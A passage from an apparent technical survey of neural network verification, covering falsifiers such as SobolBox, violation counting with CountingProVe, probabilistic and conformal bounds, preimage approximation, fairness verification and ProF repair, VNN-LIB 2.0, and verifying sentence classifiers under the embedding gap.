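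This range is too narrow whenever the search has missed the true extreme. A proof requires a range that may be too wide but is never too narrow, such as the one bound propagation gives.

Das ran the tool on 50 combinations of ACAS Xu network and property. In just over five minutes, it reported that 20 hold and 15 fail, and left 15 undecided. At least two of the 20 appear to be wrong, both for property 2, which requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory for a distant, slow intruder. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) had already reported, with 99% confidence, violation rates of at least 0.33% for network 4.1 and 1.06% for network 5.1. At a rate of 1%, 100 random samples miss every violation more than a third of the time.

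### SobolBox, benchmark by benchmark

Das later built SobolBox, which entered the 2026 competition. It starts from a Sobol sequence, a fixed list of points that covers a region more evenly than random points. The first 64 points, for example, include exactly one in each of 64 equal parts of every variable's range. SobolBox then uses two optimisers to push the most extreme outputs further and searches around the results, on the premise that violations are most likely near the extremes. It needs only the network's outputs, not its weights. Its "no violation" answers still rely on an estimated output range that may be too narrow, and its own description in the competition report calls them "high-confidence but unsound".

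SobolBox entered only 11 of the 24 benchmarks, so its overall total is a poor measure of how well it searches. The table compares SobolBox with the best result of any tool on each of the 11.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Violations: SobolBox | Violations: best tool | "No violation": SobolBox | Proofs: best verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level lattice networks | 2 | 12 | 12 | 20 | 20 |
| Safety certificates (cersyve) | 2 to 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
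| Controller approximations | 4 | 1 | 1 | 59 | 59 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 42 | 47 | 115 | 139 |
| Generated road images | 5 | 10 | 12 | 9 | 8 |
| Logic puzzles (SAT ReLU) | 2 to 100 | 49 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Sentences | 30 | 203 | 662 | 0 | 418 |
| Power grids | 22 to 402 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 62 |
| Component lifetimes | 400 to 800 | 17 | 17 | 1 | 45 |
| Slanted digits | 792 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 64 |
| Camera movements (MetaRoom) | 5,376 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 93 |

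SobolBox found 355 of the 827 violations in the fourth column, or 43%. Without the sentence benchmark, it found 152 of 165, or 92%. The number of inputs alone can't explain the poor result on the sentence networks, which have 30, because SobolBox found every violation on networks with hundreds of inputs. The time limit of 20 seconds per sentence probably matters too, since SobolBox typically took over a minute on ACAS Xu properties that hold.

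Its "no violation" answers scored well. Verifiers proved at least 203 of the 204 properties for which these answers earned credit, and all but one of the 204 concern networks with at most five inputs. In such a small space, a careful search usually finds the true maximum or minimum. It also received two penalties on the generated road images, where it got no credit for two of the 12 violations. Those penalties could be for false "no violation" answers or faulty counterexamples.

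SobolBox is still a poor substitute for a verifier on small networks. On ACAS Xu, PyRAT usually took less than two seconds to prove a property that SobolBox took more than a minute to label safe. Falsifiers are more useful on networks that verifiers can't handle, but failing to find a violation is weak evidence that none exists, however good the search. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can build a network with violations that no efficient procedure can find by querying the network.

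### When points become a proof

Testing one point can also establish the decision at nearby points if there is a limit, called a Lipschitz constant, on how fast the output can change. In the example network, the output changes by at most 0.7 times the larger of the changes in the two inputs. At (4, 0), f is 0.2, so at least one input must change by 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29, before f can reach zero. The decision is therefore positive inside the square that extends about 0.29 from (4, 0) in each direction.

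The true limit is 6/7, three times as far as the certificate reaches. The certificate falls short because it uses 0.7, the steepest slope anywhere in the box, while around (4, 0) both ReLUs are on and the slope is only 0.2. Both stay on throughout the square that extends 4/7 in each direction. With the slope of 0.2, the same test point is enough to prove that this larger square is positive.

Evaluating f at the centres of enough squares can prove a property for an entire region. The example's box divides into 16 unit squares. No point in a square differs from the centre by more than 0.5 in either input, so f differs from its value at the centre by at most 0.35. The lowest of the 16 centre values is −0.5, so f is at least −0.85 throughout the box and therefore stays above −1.

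The slope limit lets the tester draw conclusions about untested inputs. In the altered network, the extra neurons raise the steepest slope to 10.7, so the tester can certify only the inputs within 0.037 of (3, 0) and within 0.019 of (4, 0). Neither distance comes close to reaching the strip at 3.5, so the tester would see that the points leave most of the region uncovered.

A tight slope limit is hard to compute for a large network. The simplest method multiplies the limits of the individual layers. In the example, the first layer can enlarge a change by a factor of 7 (the weights 1 and 6), and the output layer multiplies it by at most 0.2. The product is 1.4, twice the true value, because the calculation ignores that a change in x2 pushes the two neurons in opposite directions. In a deep network, these overestimates multiply from layer to layer, which shrinks the certified distances. The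 number of points needed to cover a region also grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

### Counting violations exactly

A program can divide a region only where the decision changes, instead of covering it with small squares of one size. Marzari and colleagues compute the violation rate this way, a task they call #DNN-Verification. Their exact algorithm runs a verifier twice on each piece of the region, once to look for an input that violates the property and once to look for an input that satisfies it. A piece with no violations adds nothing to the count, and a piece with only violations is counted whole. Otherwise, the algorithm cuts the piece in half and repeats both checks on each half.

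One property to check is that the example network's decision is positive everywhere in its box. Cutting the box at x1 = 4 leaves a left half where the decision is always positive. Cutting the right half at x1 = 6, and then the part between 4 and 6 at x1 = 5, shows that the decision is always negative beyond 5. So 50% of the box is safe, 37.5% is unsafe, and only the part between 4 and 5 is still mixed. The violation rate is therefore between 37.5% and 50%. It is exactly 37/96, or about 38.5%, because the decision is also negative in two thin triangles between 4 and 5.

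Those triangles have slanted edges, so no finite set of upright rectangles can match them exactly. Marzari and colleagues avoid this problem by rounding the inputs to a fixed number of decimals, which leaves finitely many points to count. In their own two-input example, rounded to two decimals, the algorithm counts 8,951 violations among 10,201 points, a rate of 87.7%.

Counting the inputs that violate a property is at least as hard as verifying the property, because the property holds exactly when the count is zero. Marzari and colleagues show that this counting problem is #P-complete, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any NP problem. Their proof reuses Katz and colleagues' translation of logic puzzles into networks. Each solution of the puzzle corresponds to one violating input, so counting the violations also counts the solutions. The proof restricts the inputs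 to 0 and 1, which avoids the trouble with fractions in the original argument.

On networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons, exact counting took between three and four hours. With five or ten inputs, it had not finished after 24 hours.

### CountingProVe

Marzari and colleagues' approximate method, CountingProVe, counts the violations in one small piece of the region and scales the result up. It starts by sampling the region for violations. It then cuts the region at their median along one input, so that about half of the violations lie on each side, and tosses a coin to decide which side to keep. After s cuts, the remaining piece is small enough for an exact count. The estimate is

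2^(s − β) × (violation rate in the piece) × (the piece's share of the region),

where β is a small positive number that lowers the estimate slightly.

If we ignore β and cut the example network's box at x2 = 0 and then, in the upper half, at x1 = 6.46, the median of the negative inputs there, both pieces of the upper half give the same estimate. The right-hand piece is entirely negative and covers 9.64% of the box, which gives an estimate of 4 × 9.64% = 38.5%. The left-hand piece is 23.9% negative and covers 40.4% of the box, which also gives 38.5%. If the second cut is at x1 = 6 instead, the right-hand piece gives 50% and the left-hand piece gives 27.1%. Both estimates are wrong, but the coin flip is equally likely to pick either piece, so they still average 38.5%.

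With β = 0.02, CountingProVe's estimates average about 98.6% of the true rate. Because they are never negative, Markov's inequality implies that each one exceeds the true rate with a probability of at most 98.6%. That bound is too weak to be useful for a single estimate, but CountingProVe makes t independent estimates and keeps the lowest. The result is too high only if all of them are, which has a probability of at most 2^(−βt), or about 0.8% when t is 350. Badly placed cuts make the lowest estimate lower and therefore less informative, but they don't affect this guarantee.

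Applying the same method to the safe inputs and subtracting the result from 100% gives an upper limit on the violation rate. On one two-input network with a true rate of 55.22%, the calculation took 34 minutes and gave lower and upper limits of 54.13% and 57.5%. With β = 1.5 and five repetitions, it took 32 seconds, but the limits widened to 19.39% and 84.35%.

Marzari and colleagues applied CountingProVe to property 2 on 34 ACAS Xu networks. Each network took about four hours, and the intervals were 2.83 percentage points wide on average. Network 2.7 had the highest lower limit, with an interval from 2.35% to 5.22%. The interval for network 4.9 was 0.10% to 2.61%.

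Marzari and colleagues say one purpose of counting is to help engineers choose the safest of several networks that all violate a property. These intervals are too wide for that, because all 34 contain 2.4% and so don't show that any network is safer than another. They also can't distinguish rare violations from none. The interval for network 3.3 starts at 0%, and a separate run of α,β-CROWN by Marzari and colleagues proved that the property holds on that network.

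Plain sampling would have done better than CountingProVe on ACAS Xu, where CountingProVe uses 3 million samples just to place each cut. The same number of uniform samples from the original region would estimate the violation rate to within 0.1 percentage points at 99% confidence, and networks this small can process them in seconds. Marzari and colleagues compare their method with exact counting, a much weaker baseline for this purpose.

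### Showing where the violations are

Splitting a region can prove that whole pieces of it are safe or unsafe, which sampling can't do. ProVe, the program that CountingProVe uses for its final counts, propagates intervals through the network and keeps splitting the pieces it can't yet prove safe or unsafe. Corsi and colleagues use it to draw maps of unsafe inputs. ProVe stops at a chosen precision, so a thin band along the decision boundary may remain unresolved.

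In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) use such pieces to calculate limits on the probability of a safe output. They assume that noise makes the inputs follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. If the inputs are independent, the probability of landing in a box is the product of the probabilities that each input falls within its range, which are easy to calculate. Adding up the probabilities of the boxes that a verifier has proved safe gives the lower limit. Subtracting the probabilities of the boxes proved unsafe from 100% gives the upper limit.

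The program always works next on the unsettled box with the highest probability. It samples inputs there, keeps mostly those whose outputs lie near the boundary between safe and unsafe, and fits a regression tree to them. It then cuts the box along the tree's branches, which is meant to leave large boxes wholly on one side of the boundary. The bound-propagation method CROWN checks each new box. Sampling affects only the choice of cuts, so a poor sample slows the program but doesn't make the limits wrong. Li and colleagues report speedups of up to ten times over basic branch and bound, in tests that included ACAS Xu and a rocket lander. The limits are guaranteed for the assumed distribution, so they are less relevant if real inputs follow a different one.

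Leaving out the proof for each box reduces computation. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) fits decision trees to samples and picks out the boxes that the trees consistently classify as violating. With high confidence, these boxes cover at least a chosen share of the unsafe volume, but they may also include safe inputs. *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation* accepts this error because treating an unsafe input as safe would be worse.

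### Very rare violations

When violations are too rare for plain sampling, a common way to estimate their share is multilevel splitting, which approaches them in stages. It starts with perhaps 1,000 random inputs and keeps the 10% whose outputs are closest to a violation. It copies these to make a new set of 1,000 and moves the copies at random, rejecting any move that takes the output further from a violation than the worst of the kept inputs. It then keeps the closest 10% of the new set and repeats the process. If it takes ten such stages to reach the violations, their share is about 0.1^10, or 10^−10. With 100 moves per input at each stage, this takes about a million evaluations, compared with the 3 × 10^10 that plain sampling needs for a good chance of finding one violation. The same idea can help estimate how often a language model produces a rare output.

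The estimate can be badly wrong if the violations lie in an isolated pocket. If the strip in the altered network were a thousand times thinner, the initial inputs would probably miss it, and the later stages would concentrate on the corners at (4, 1) and (4, −1), where f falls to zero but no lower. The method would report no violations, although f is −0.7 in the middle of the original strip and could be just as low in a thinner one.

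Conformal methods give a guarantee about the next input instead of the whole region. Suppose an engineer runs a network on 999 inputs from some distribution and records the lowest output. If one more input comes from the same distribution, all 1,000 are equally likely to have the lowest output, apart from ties. The new output therefore has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling below the recorded minimum. If that minimum is positive, the engineer has some assurance that the next output will be too.

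This reasoning needs no information about the network's size or structure, so it is attractive for large networks. The verifiers NNV and n2v include a conformal mode, and NNV's developers acknowledge that its guarantees are only probabilistic. The probability of 1 in 1,000 is an average over all sets of 999 inputs the engineer might have drawn, so a particular set can be misleading. This probability also no longer applies if the distribution changes or someone chooses the next input deliberately.

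### Preimages

The preimage of a decision is the set of all inputs that lead to it, which was called the weakest precondition earlier. Finding the exact preimage requires too much computation for most networks. In *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, Björklund, Zaitsev and Kwiatkowska (2025) therefore build on an earlier algorithm, PREMAP, to compute a smaller set in which every input provably leads to the required output.

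The method uses the same linear bounds as a verifier. For the example network with x1 between 0 and 4 and x2 between 0 and 1, linear relaxation gave

f ≥ 0.76 − 0.14 x1 − 0.36 x2.

This bound was too loose to prove the whole region positive, but its right-hand side is at least 0 on about 94% of the region, which proves the decision positive there. Splitting on the second ReLU then covers the rest. A user can stop the algorithm at any time and keep a valid set, whereas a verifier that runs out of time on the same property returns only "unknown".

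PREMAP estimates the size of the set by sampling. It counts how many random inputs fall inside the set and how many lead to the required output, and it stops when the ratio of the first count to the second is high enough. The proof covers every input in the set, but the reported coverage has sampling error.

Björklund and colleagues apply the method to patches on images, such as graffiti or a sunbeam on a traffic sign. They fix a rectangle's position and let its pixels take any colour. The original PREMAP could not handle the convolutional networks they tested, but their version produced certificates for networks that classify traffic signs, house numbers and CIFAR photographs. It also ran at least ten times faster on control tasks. If the set covers 99% of the possible colourings, a random patch has at most about a 1% chance of changing the decision. But an attacker would look in the remaining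 1%, where the certificate gives no guarantee.

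## Checking that related inputs get matching decisions

A relational property compares a network's outputs on two or more inputs. The best known is individual fairness. For example, a lending network should give the same decision to two loan applicants who differ only in sex, and checking this requires comparing both decisions.

### Who counts as similar

Ma and colleagues define individual fairness by comparing similar people. Each input describes a person, and some of its attributes, such as sex, race or age, are protected. For an input x, the set S(x) contains every input that matches x on all unprotected attributes and differs on at least one protected attribute. If any member of S(x) gets a different decision from x, x is an "individual discriminatory instance".

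A relaxed form of the definition also lets each unprotected attribute differ by up to a chosen amount ε. Two people who work 40 and 41 hours a week can then count as similar.

In the example network, let x1 be protected and let x2 differ by up to 1. The set for (4, 0) is then the whole box. The network accepts (4, 0) and refuses (8, 1), so (4, 0) is a discriminatory instance. It is also discriminatory under the strict definition, because the network refuses (6, 0).

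If x2 is the protected attribute instead and x1 must match exactly, mismatches occur only where x1 is between 4 and 5, because the decision doesn't depend on x2 elsewhere. Everyone in that band has a counterpart who gets the opposite decision. The band makes up 12.5% of the box, but the refusals inside it cover only about 1% of the box. A tester who compared each person with one random counterpart would find a mismatch for about 1.9% of people and might conclude that the problem was small.

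### Two copies of the same network

Joining two copies of a network lets a verifier built for single inputs check pairs. The combined network takes the attributes of two people and returns both outputs. For strict fairness, the two copies share the unprotected inputs. The verifier then looks for values that make the first output at least 0 and the second negative. If there are none, the network is fair to everyone in the region.

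When x2 is the protected input, the combined example network has three inputs (x1 and two values of x2) and four hidden neurons. One violation occurs at x1 = 4.5, where the first copy outputs 0.1 for x2 = 0 and the second outputs −0.05 for x2 = 1.

The second copy doubles the number of neurons. For an ACAS Xu network, 300 ReLUs become 600, and the number of conceivable on-off patterns rises from 2^300 to 2^600. Any linear region of the first copy can occur with any region of the second, so the three regions of the example network give up to nine combinations.

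Loose bounds are another difficulty. Suppose the property is that f never increases when x1 increases. Interval bounds place each copy's output between −1.8 and 1, so they can't rule out the second output exceeding the first by 2.8. Even the exact range, from −0.6 to 1, would allow an increase of 1.6. Banerjee and Singh point out in *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* that verifiers designed for single runs are imprecise on relational properties for this kind of reason.

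The remedy is to bound the difference between the two runs. If x1 grows by d, each hidden neuron's input also grows by d. When a ReLU's input rises, its output never falls and rises by at most the same amount, so each neuron's output grows by between 0 and d. Both output weights are −0.1, so f changes by between −0.2d and 0. This proves the property in one pass. In *Input-Relational Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Banerjee, Xu and Singh track such differences through every layer of a network.

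The same approach works for global robustness, which limits how far the outputs may differ for any two inputs within ε of each other. For the example network, multiplying the limits of the two layers gives 1.4ε, twice the true limit of 0.7ε. Linear relaxation of the differences gives 0.8ε.

### One person or every possible pair

Checking fairness around one person takes much less computation than checking it across the whole input space. Running the network on that person gives the decision, and the verifier only has to prove that everyone else in the similar set gets the same decision. This is an ordinary property of a single network. But the proof does not cover the next applicant, who will probably have different unprotected attributes and therefore a different similar set.

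A global proof takes more computation but also covers future inputs. For example, once a verifier has proved that changing each input by up to ε changes f by at most 0.7ε, running the network once on a new input is often enough to show that small changes can't alter the decision. For changes of up to 0.1 in each input, this test is inconclusive only where f lies between −0.07 and 0.07, about 10% of the box.

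Ma and colleagues summarise three of the verifiers designed for individual fairness. DeepGemini translates the fairness condition into logical formulas for a general solver, which limits the size of network it can handle. Fairify divides the problem into parts and, in each part, removes the neurons that don't matter. FairQuant starts with rough bounds, refines them where necessary, and reports what proportion of inputs it can certify as fair or unfair. For the example network with x2 protected, such a calculation could show, after cutting the box at x1 = 4 and x1 = 5, that exactly 87.5% of it is fair and 12.5% is unfair. The latest version of NNV, a general-purpose verifier, also covers fairness, according to Ladner and colleagues.

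### ProF: repairing whole sets of similar people

Ma and colleagues propose ProF, a method that repairs unfair decisions by changing the network's weights. It starts from a repair set of 100 people in the training data and adjusts the weights until, for each person, everyone in that person's similar set gets the same decision. Earlier methods adjust the network using sampled pairs of similar people, so people who were not sampled may still get a different decision from others in their similar set.

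The first step works on every layer except the last. For each similar set, interval bounds give a range for every neuron in the last hidden layer. If all these ranges had zero width, the output layer would receive identical values for everyone in the set and the decisions would have to match. ProF uses 200 steps of gradient descent to narrow the ranges, while penalising errors on a sample of training data, usually 500 examples, to preserve the network's accuracy.

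Narrower ranges alone don't guarantee matching decisions, so the second step changes the output layer. It searches for the smallest total change to the layer's weights and bias that makes f provably at least 0 throughout each set or provably negative throughout it. Choosing between the two requires one yes-or-no variable per person in the repair set, so the number of these variables doesn't depend on the size of the network. These variables make the task a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers.

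Ma and colleagues use the example network to show why this step needs better bounds than plain intervals. The similar set for (4, 0) is the whole box, and interval bounds allow both hidden neurons, h1 and h2, to reach 14 at once. To keep f at 0 or above in that impossible case, both output weights must shrink from −0.1 to −1/28, a total change of about 0.129. ProF instead uses linear bounds that keep the inputs:

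h1 ≤ 0.7 (x1 + 6 x2) + 4.2 and h2 ≤ 0.7 (x1 − 6 x2) + 4.2.

Adding them cancels x2 and gives h1 + h2 ≤ 1.4 x1 + 8.4, which is at most 19.6. Output weights of −1/19.6 are therefore small enough, and the total change falls to about 0.098. The true maximum of h1 + h2 is 16, so with exact bounds a change of 0.075 would be enough.

One obstacle remains. The program has to choose new weights and also allow for the worst values of h1 and h2, and multiplying unknown weights by unknown neuron values makes the problem non-linear. Linear programming duality avoids this by replacing the search for the worst case with a search for multipliers that prove a limit, much like those in the proof certificates described earlier. If both new weights are −w, multiplying the two bounds above by w and the limit x1 ≤ 8 by 1.4w shows that the neurons lower f by at most

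4.2w + 4.2w + 8 × 1.4w = 19.6w.

Here w is multiplied only by constants, so the problem is linear again and a standard solver can handle it.

The repaired example network accepts everyone in the box. The similar set is the whole box, so the only alternative was to refuse everyone. For any network, setting all the output weights to zero always solves the second step, because every input then gets the same decision. ProF looks for the smallest change, which makes this outcome less likely but does not rule it out.

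### Results on four datasets

Ma and colleagues tested ProF on networks from the Fairify and FairQuant studies. The networks predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 (Adult), whether a defendant will reoffend (Compas), whether an applicant is creditworthy (German Credit) and whether a bank client will take out a term deposit (Bank Marketing). Pairing each dataset with each of its protected attributes (sex, race or age) gave nine settings.

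They compared ProF with three other methods. FLIP retrains the network on copies of the data with the protected attribute changed. CARE looks for the neurons responsible for the unfairness and adjusts them. GRFT retrains the network to bring its outputs closer together on pairs of inputs that get different decisions. The table gives averages over the nine settings.

| Network | Unfair in the repair set | Unfair in the full dataset | Unfair among random inputs | Change in accuracy, in points |
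|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.22% | 10.06% | 4.79% | |
| FLIP | 3.56% | 4.13% | 1.90% | −1.81 |
| CARE | 3.33% | 4.54% | 3.49% | −2.37 |
| GRFT | 2.78% | 3.02% | 1.31% | −3.32 |
| ProF | 0% | 0.43% | 0.33% | −2.27 |

Ma and colleagues report that ProF reduced unfairness by 95.93% on the full datasets and by 93.16% on the random inputs, compared with 71.44% and 72.67% for GRFT, the best of the other methods. ProF's two figures are average reductions, although the abstract introduces them with "up to". In four of the nine settings, ProF removed every discriminatory instance found in the dataset. The 95.93% figure is slightly too high because it is based on an original average of 10.56%. The nine published values average 10.06%, which makes the reduction 95.7%.

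The averages depend heavily on one setting, age in the Compas data, which accounts for almost half of all the unfairness in the full-dataset column. ProF did especially well there, cutting the rate from 44.86% to 0.49%. If each setting counts equally, ProF's lead is smaller, with an average reduction on the full datasets of about 89%, compared with 78% for GRFT. For race in the Adult data, GRFT left fewer discriminatory instances in the dataset than ProF (0.64% against 1.48%).

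Only the zero in the repair-set column is guaranteed, and the guarantee covers the similar sets of the 100 people used in each repair. The other figures are measurements. Ma and colleagues sampled 100,000 random inputs to represent what they call the entire input space. They also sampled from any similar set that was infinite, so they may have missed some discriminatory instances, as the tester did in the example with one random counterpart per person. The full datasets also include the people in the repair set, who make up a tenth of German Credit.

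As a further check, four fairness-testing programs searched the repaired networks for discriminatory instances. On average, they found 84% to 95% fewer instances than in the original networks after ProF's repairs, and 37% to 63% fewer after GRFT's. Some individual results were weaker. For race in the Adult data, one program still found 74% as many instances after ProF's repair as before.

ProF also did well on harder versions of the task. With two protected attributes, it reduced unfairness by 93% on the datasets and 90% on random inputs. With the relaxed definition, which for the Adult data allowed a difference of one working hour a week, both reductions were about 92%. In the relaxed tests, FLIP slightly increased unfairness in the repair set, probably because its altered copies change only the protected attribute. A ProF repair with one protected attribute took 18 seconds on average.

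The networks repaired on German Credit may avoid discrimination by giving every applicant the same decision. After the repairs for sex and for age, both networks had an accuracy of 69.67%, with no discriminatory instances in the dataset or among the random inputs. About 70% of the applicants in the dataset are good risks, so a network that approved everyone would have about the same accuracy and would never discriminate. The share of applicants that each repaired network refuses would show whether this happened.

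### Larger inputs, no smaller outputs

Monotonicity is easier to justify than fairness in some applications because it follows from what the output means. For example, a database plans how to run a query using an estimate of how many rows the query will return. Widening the range of values a query covers can't reduce the number of rows it matches, so a network that produces these estimates should never give a lower estimate when the range widens.

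The NN4Sys benchmark in the 2026 competition includes this monotonicity property for networks that estimate row counts, and a similar one for networks that choose the quality of streamed video. It also includes limits on prediction errors. Ladner and colleagues do not report results for the two kinds separately, but α,β-CROWN proved all 194 instances, so every monotonicity property in the benchmark holds. Vibecheck proved 184, PyRAT 163 and NeuralSAT 121, while no other tool proved more than 37. The networks have between 33,000 and 37 million parameters.

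The engine-life benchmark from Collins Aerospace includes a local version of monotonicity. Some of its properties start from one set of sensor readings, shift them in one direction by 5% to 20% and compare the new estimate of the component's remaining life with the original. The original estimate is a known number, so a verifier needs only one copy of the network. The benchmark also includes robustness properties and limits on the estimate. Seven tools settled all 62 instances, of which 45 hold and 17 fail.

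A network can pass a local check of this kind without being monotonic. The altered example network's output drops sharply in a thin strip around x1 = 3.5. Along x2 = 0, its output at x1 = 3 is 0.4, and no larger x1 gives a higher output, so the local property "f does not rise above its value at x1 = 3" holds. But the output rises from −0.7 to 0.28 between x1 = 3.5 and x1 = 3.6, and only a check that varies both of the inputs being compared would find this.

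### A standard language for pairs

Verifiers read properties in a shared language called VNN-LIB. A VNN-LIB file describes the conditions a counterexample must meet, and the verifier either finds one or proves that none exists. Version 1.0 assumed a single network with one input and one output, so it had no direct way to compare two runs of the network.

People worked around this by merging the copies into one larger network before verification. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object to this workaround in *VNN-LIB 2.0* for two reasons. A verifier can't share bounds between the copies, because the merged network doesn't mark them as identical. The proof also applies to the merged file, not the one that people will use in practice.

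Version 1.0 of the format caused similar trouble for some properties of a single network. In a benchmark for an aircraft taxiing controller, the permitted output depends on the input, so the proposers had to add connections that carry the inputs through to the output layer, where the format could refer to them.

Version 2.0 lets a file declare several networks, each with its own inputs and outputs. The label "equal-to" marks two declarations as the same network, which is necessary for checking monotonicity, individual fairness and global robustness. To check the example network for fairness with x2 protected, an engineer would declare it twice, require x1 to be the same in both copies, and ask whether the first copy's output can be at least 0 while the second's is below 0. Another label, "isomorphic-to", marks networks with the same structure but different weights, which is useful for checking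 whether retraining a network or storing its weights less precisely has changed its decisions.

To check that two such networks agree, a property has to compare their decisions, because close outputs can still give different decisions. If less precise storage changed the example network's output weights from −0.1 to −0.102, its output would never change by more than 0.032. But at (4.95, 0) the output would go from 0.01 to about −0.01, which changes the decision.

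Version 2.0 also requires users to state which kind of numbers a proof is about. They can specify a floating-point format or choose the type "real", which lets the verifier treat the network as an ideal one without rounding. This makes the assumption of no rounding explicit, though the ideal network still differs from the one in use. Roy and colleagues checked the consistency of the whole standard with Agda, a program for writing machine-checked proofs.

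*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced the new format in December 2025. By the following summer, every benchmark in the competition's main track was available in that format, though tools could use the old one if a benchmark included something they didn't support.

Two new ACAS Xu benchmarks in the extended track, monotonic_acasxu_2026 and isomorphic_acasxu_2026, exist only in the new format. Each has 50 instances with an average time limit of about 100 seconds. Ladner and colleagues had not received a description of either benchmark when they wrote their report, so the exact properties are unclear. Judging by the names and the labels in VNN-LIB 2.0, the first probably compares two runs of one network and the second two networks with the same structure. A natural monotonicity property is that the score for "clear of conflict" never gets worse as the intruder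 moves further away, but the benchmark may well use a different one.

α,β-CROWN earned the maximum of 600 points across the six benchmarks in the extended track, so no tool did better on either of these two benchmarks. CORA entered only these two in that track and earned 158 of a possible 200 points. The scores are relative to the best tool and do not show how many instances each tool settled.

### When similar people should get different decisions

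A common objection to individual fairness is that identical treatment is not always fair. For example, doctors use a lower haemoglobin threshold to diagnose anaemia in women than in men. If a man and a woman had the same reading, between the two thresholds, a network that gave them the same diagnosis would satisfy the definition but be wrong about one of them. Sex could reasonably be left out of the protected attributes for this task, but someone has to decide which differences matter before verification begins, and a verifier can't help with that decision.

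The strict definition can also be too easy to satisfy. If a lender removes sex from the network's inputs, changing an applicant's sex can't change the decision, and the proof is trivial. But occupation, working hours or shopping habits may still reveal much of the same information, and the network may still refuse women more often than equally reliable men. Group fairness addresses this by comparing outcomes across groups, for example by requiring similar approval rates. Ma and colleagues note that group fairness can miss unfairness to individuals. A lender could approve half of its male and half of its female applicants even if changing an applicant's sex would often reverse the decision.

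Some violations involve people who could not exist. The Adult data record family relationships with labels such as "husband", so changing only the person's sex can produce a female husband. Changing only the age can produce an 18-year-old with a doctorate. A different decision for such an input may be harmless in practice, but it counts as much as any other violation. Excluding these impossible combinations from the region would make the result more relevant, but someone would first have to list them.

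Another problem with applying the relaxed definition to everyone is that the decision could not depend on working hours at all. Any rule that close inputs must always get the same decision has this problem, because a chain of small steps links applicants with very different hours, and the decision cannot change at any step. ProF avoids this because it guarantees matching decisions only around 100 people, whose sets need not form such a chain. A lender who wants working hours to count has to accept that two nearly identical applicants on either side of some threshold will get different decisions.

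## Checking the consistency of language models

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for each possible next token. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks whose layers combine information from different positions in the text. One natural requirement, similar to individual fairness, is that people who ask the same question in different words should get the same answer, but it is hard to decide which questions are the same.

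For an aircraft network, two numbers describe the range of distances to check, but text has no such ranges. GPT-2, an early language model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about 10^94 sequences of 20 tokens, most of them nonsense. For sequences that do make sense, the number of changed words is a poor measure of how much their meanings differ. Adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning, while "Are you a robot?" and "Am I speaking with a person?" ask the same thing with almost no words in common. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), no one has yet developed a mathematical model that adequately describes tokens and changes of meaning.

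In practice, people build the region from examples. They may allow each word to change to a synonym, or have a program generate rewordings. A 20-word sentence with five synonyms for each word has 6^20 versions, or about 3.7 quadrillion. A person or another language model also has to check whether each kind of change preserves the meaning, and either can be wrong.

### Boxes around sentences

The safeNLP benchmark, which supplied the sentence classifiers in the 2026 competition, turns this into a problem that ordinary verifiers can handle. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) describes its method, which uses small classifiers to screen questions before a chatbot answers them. One classifier detects questions about whether the user is talking to a human, which a chatbot may have a legal duty to answer honestly. The other detects medical queries.

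For each question of the relevant type, a program produces versions with typing errors and missing or repeated words, and a language model called Vicuna produces freer rephrasings. Another model, Sentence-BERT, converts each version into an embedding, a list of numbers (30 in safeNLP) meant to place sentences with similar meanings close together. The property to verify is that the classifier gives the relevant label to every point in the smallest box containing the embeddings of all the versions.

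Each classifier has a single hidden layer of 128 ReLUs and about 4,200 parameters, a third as many as an ACAS Xu network. In the competition that Ladner and colleagues describe, the property held on 418 of the 1,080 boxes and failed on the rest. The proofs cover only the classifier, not the embedding model that produces its inputs, which has 22 million parameters in Casadio and colleagues' main experiments.

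### The embedding gap

A box in 30 dimensions has over a billion corners. If the embeddings of a sentence and six rewordings define the box, they can occupy at most seven of those corners, and almost every other point in the box corresponds to no sentence. Casadio and colleagues call this mismatch between points and sentences the embedding gap.

The gap limits what a verifier's results show, whether it finds a violation or proves that there is none. A violation may be an embedding that no sentence produces, and no one can check this by reading it, because there is no general way to turn an embedding back into a sentence. A proof may cover hardly any sentences except the original.

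Casadio and colleagues measured how many sentences a box covers by generating 144,500 reworded questions about robots and 11,209 reworded medical queries, then counting how many had embeddings inside the boxes. They compared boxes fitted to rewordings with cubes that let each of the 30 numbers in an embedding change by up to a fixed amount ε. The classifiers in this table were trained in the ordinary way, and the verifier was ERAN, which uses bound propagation.

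| Region | Robot questions: regions proved | Robot questions: rewordings inside | Medical queries: regions proved | Medical queries: rewordings inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes, ε = 0.005 | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Cubes, ε = 0.05 | 0.00% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Boxes fitted to rewordings | 1.80% | 47.67% | 50.09% | 28.74% |
| One large box, shrunk to exclude other sentences | 0.00% | 50.91% | 0.00% | 37.13% |

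ERAN produced the most proofs for the smallest cubes, but these contain just ten of the reworded medical queries. Cubes ten times as wide contain far more, but ERAN could verify almost none of those cubes. The fitted boxes are a better compromise. On medical queries, they contain about as many rewordings as the wider cubes, and ERAN verified ten times as many boxes as wider cubes.

Part of the improvement comes from rotating the boxes. In two dimensions, if the embeddings lie near a diagonal line, an upright box around them is mostly empty, while a tilted box can be thin. Casadio and colleagues find the directions in which the embeddings vary most and align the box with those directions.

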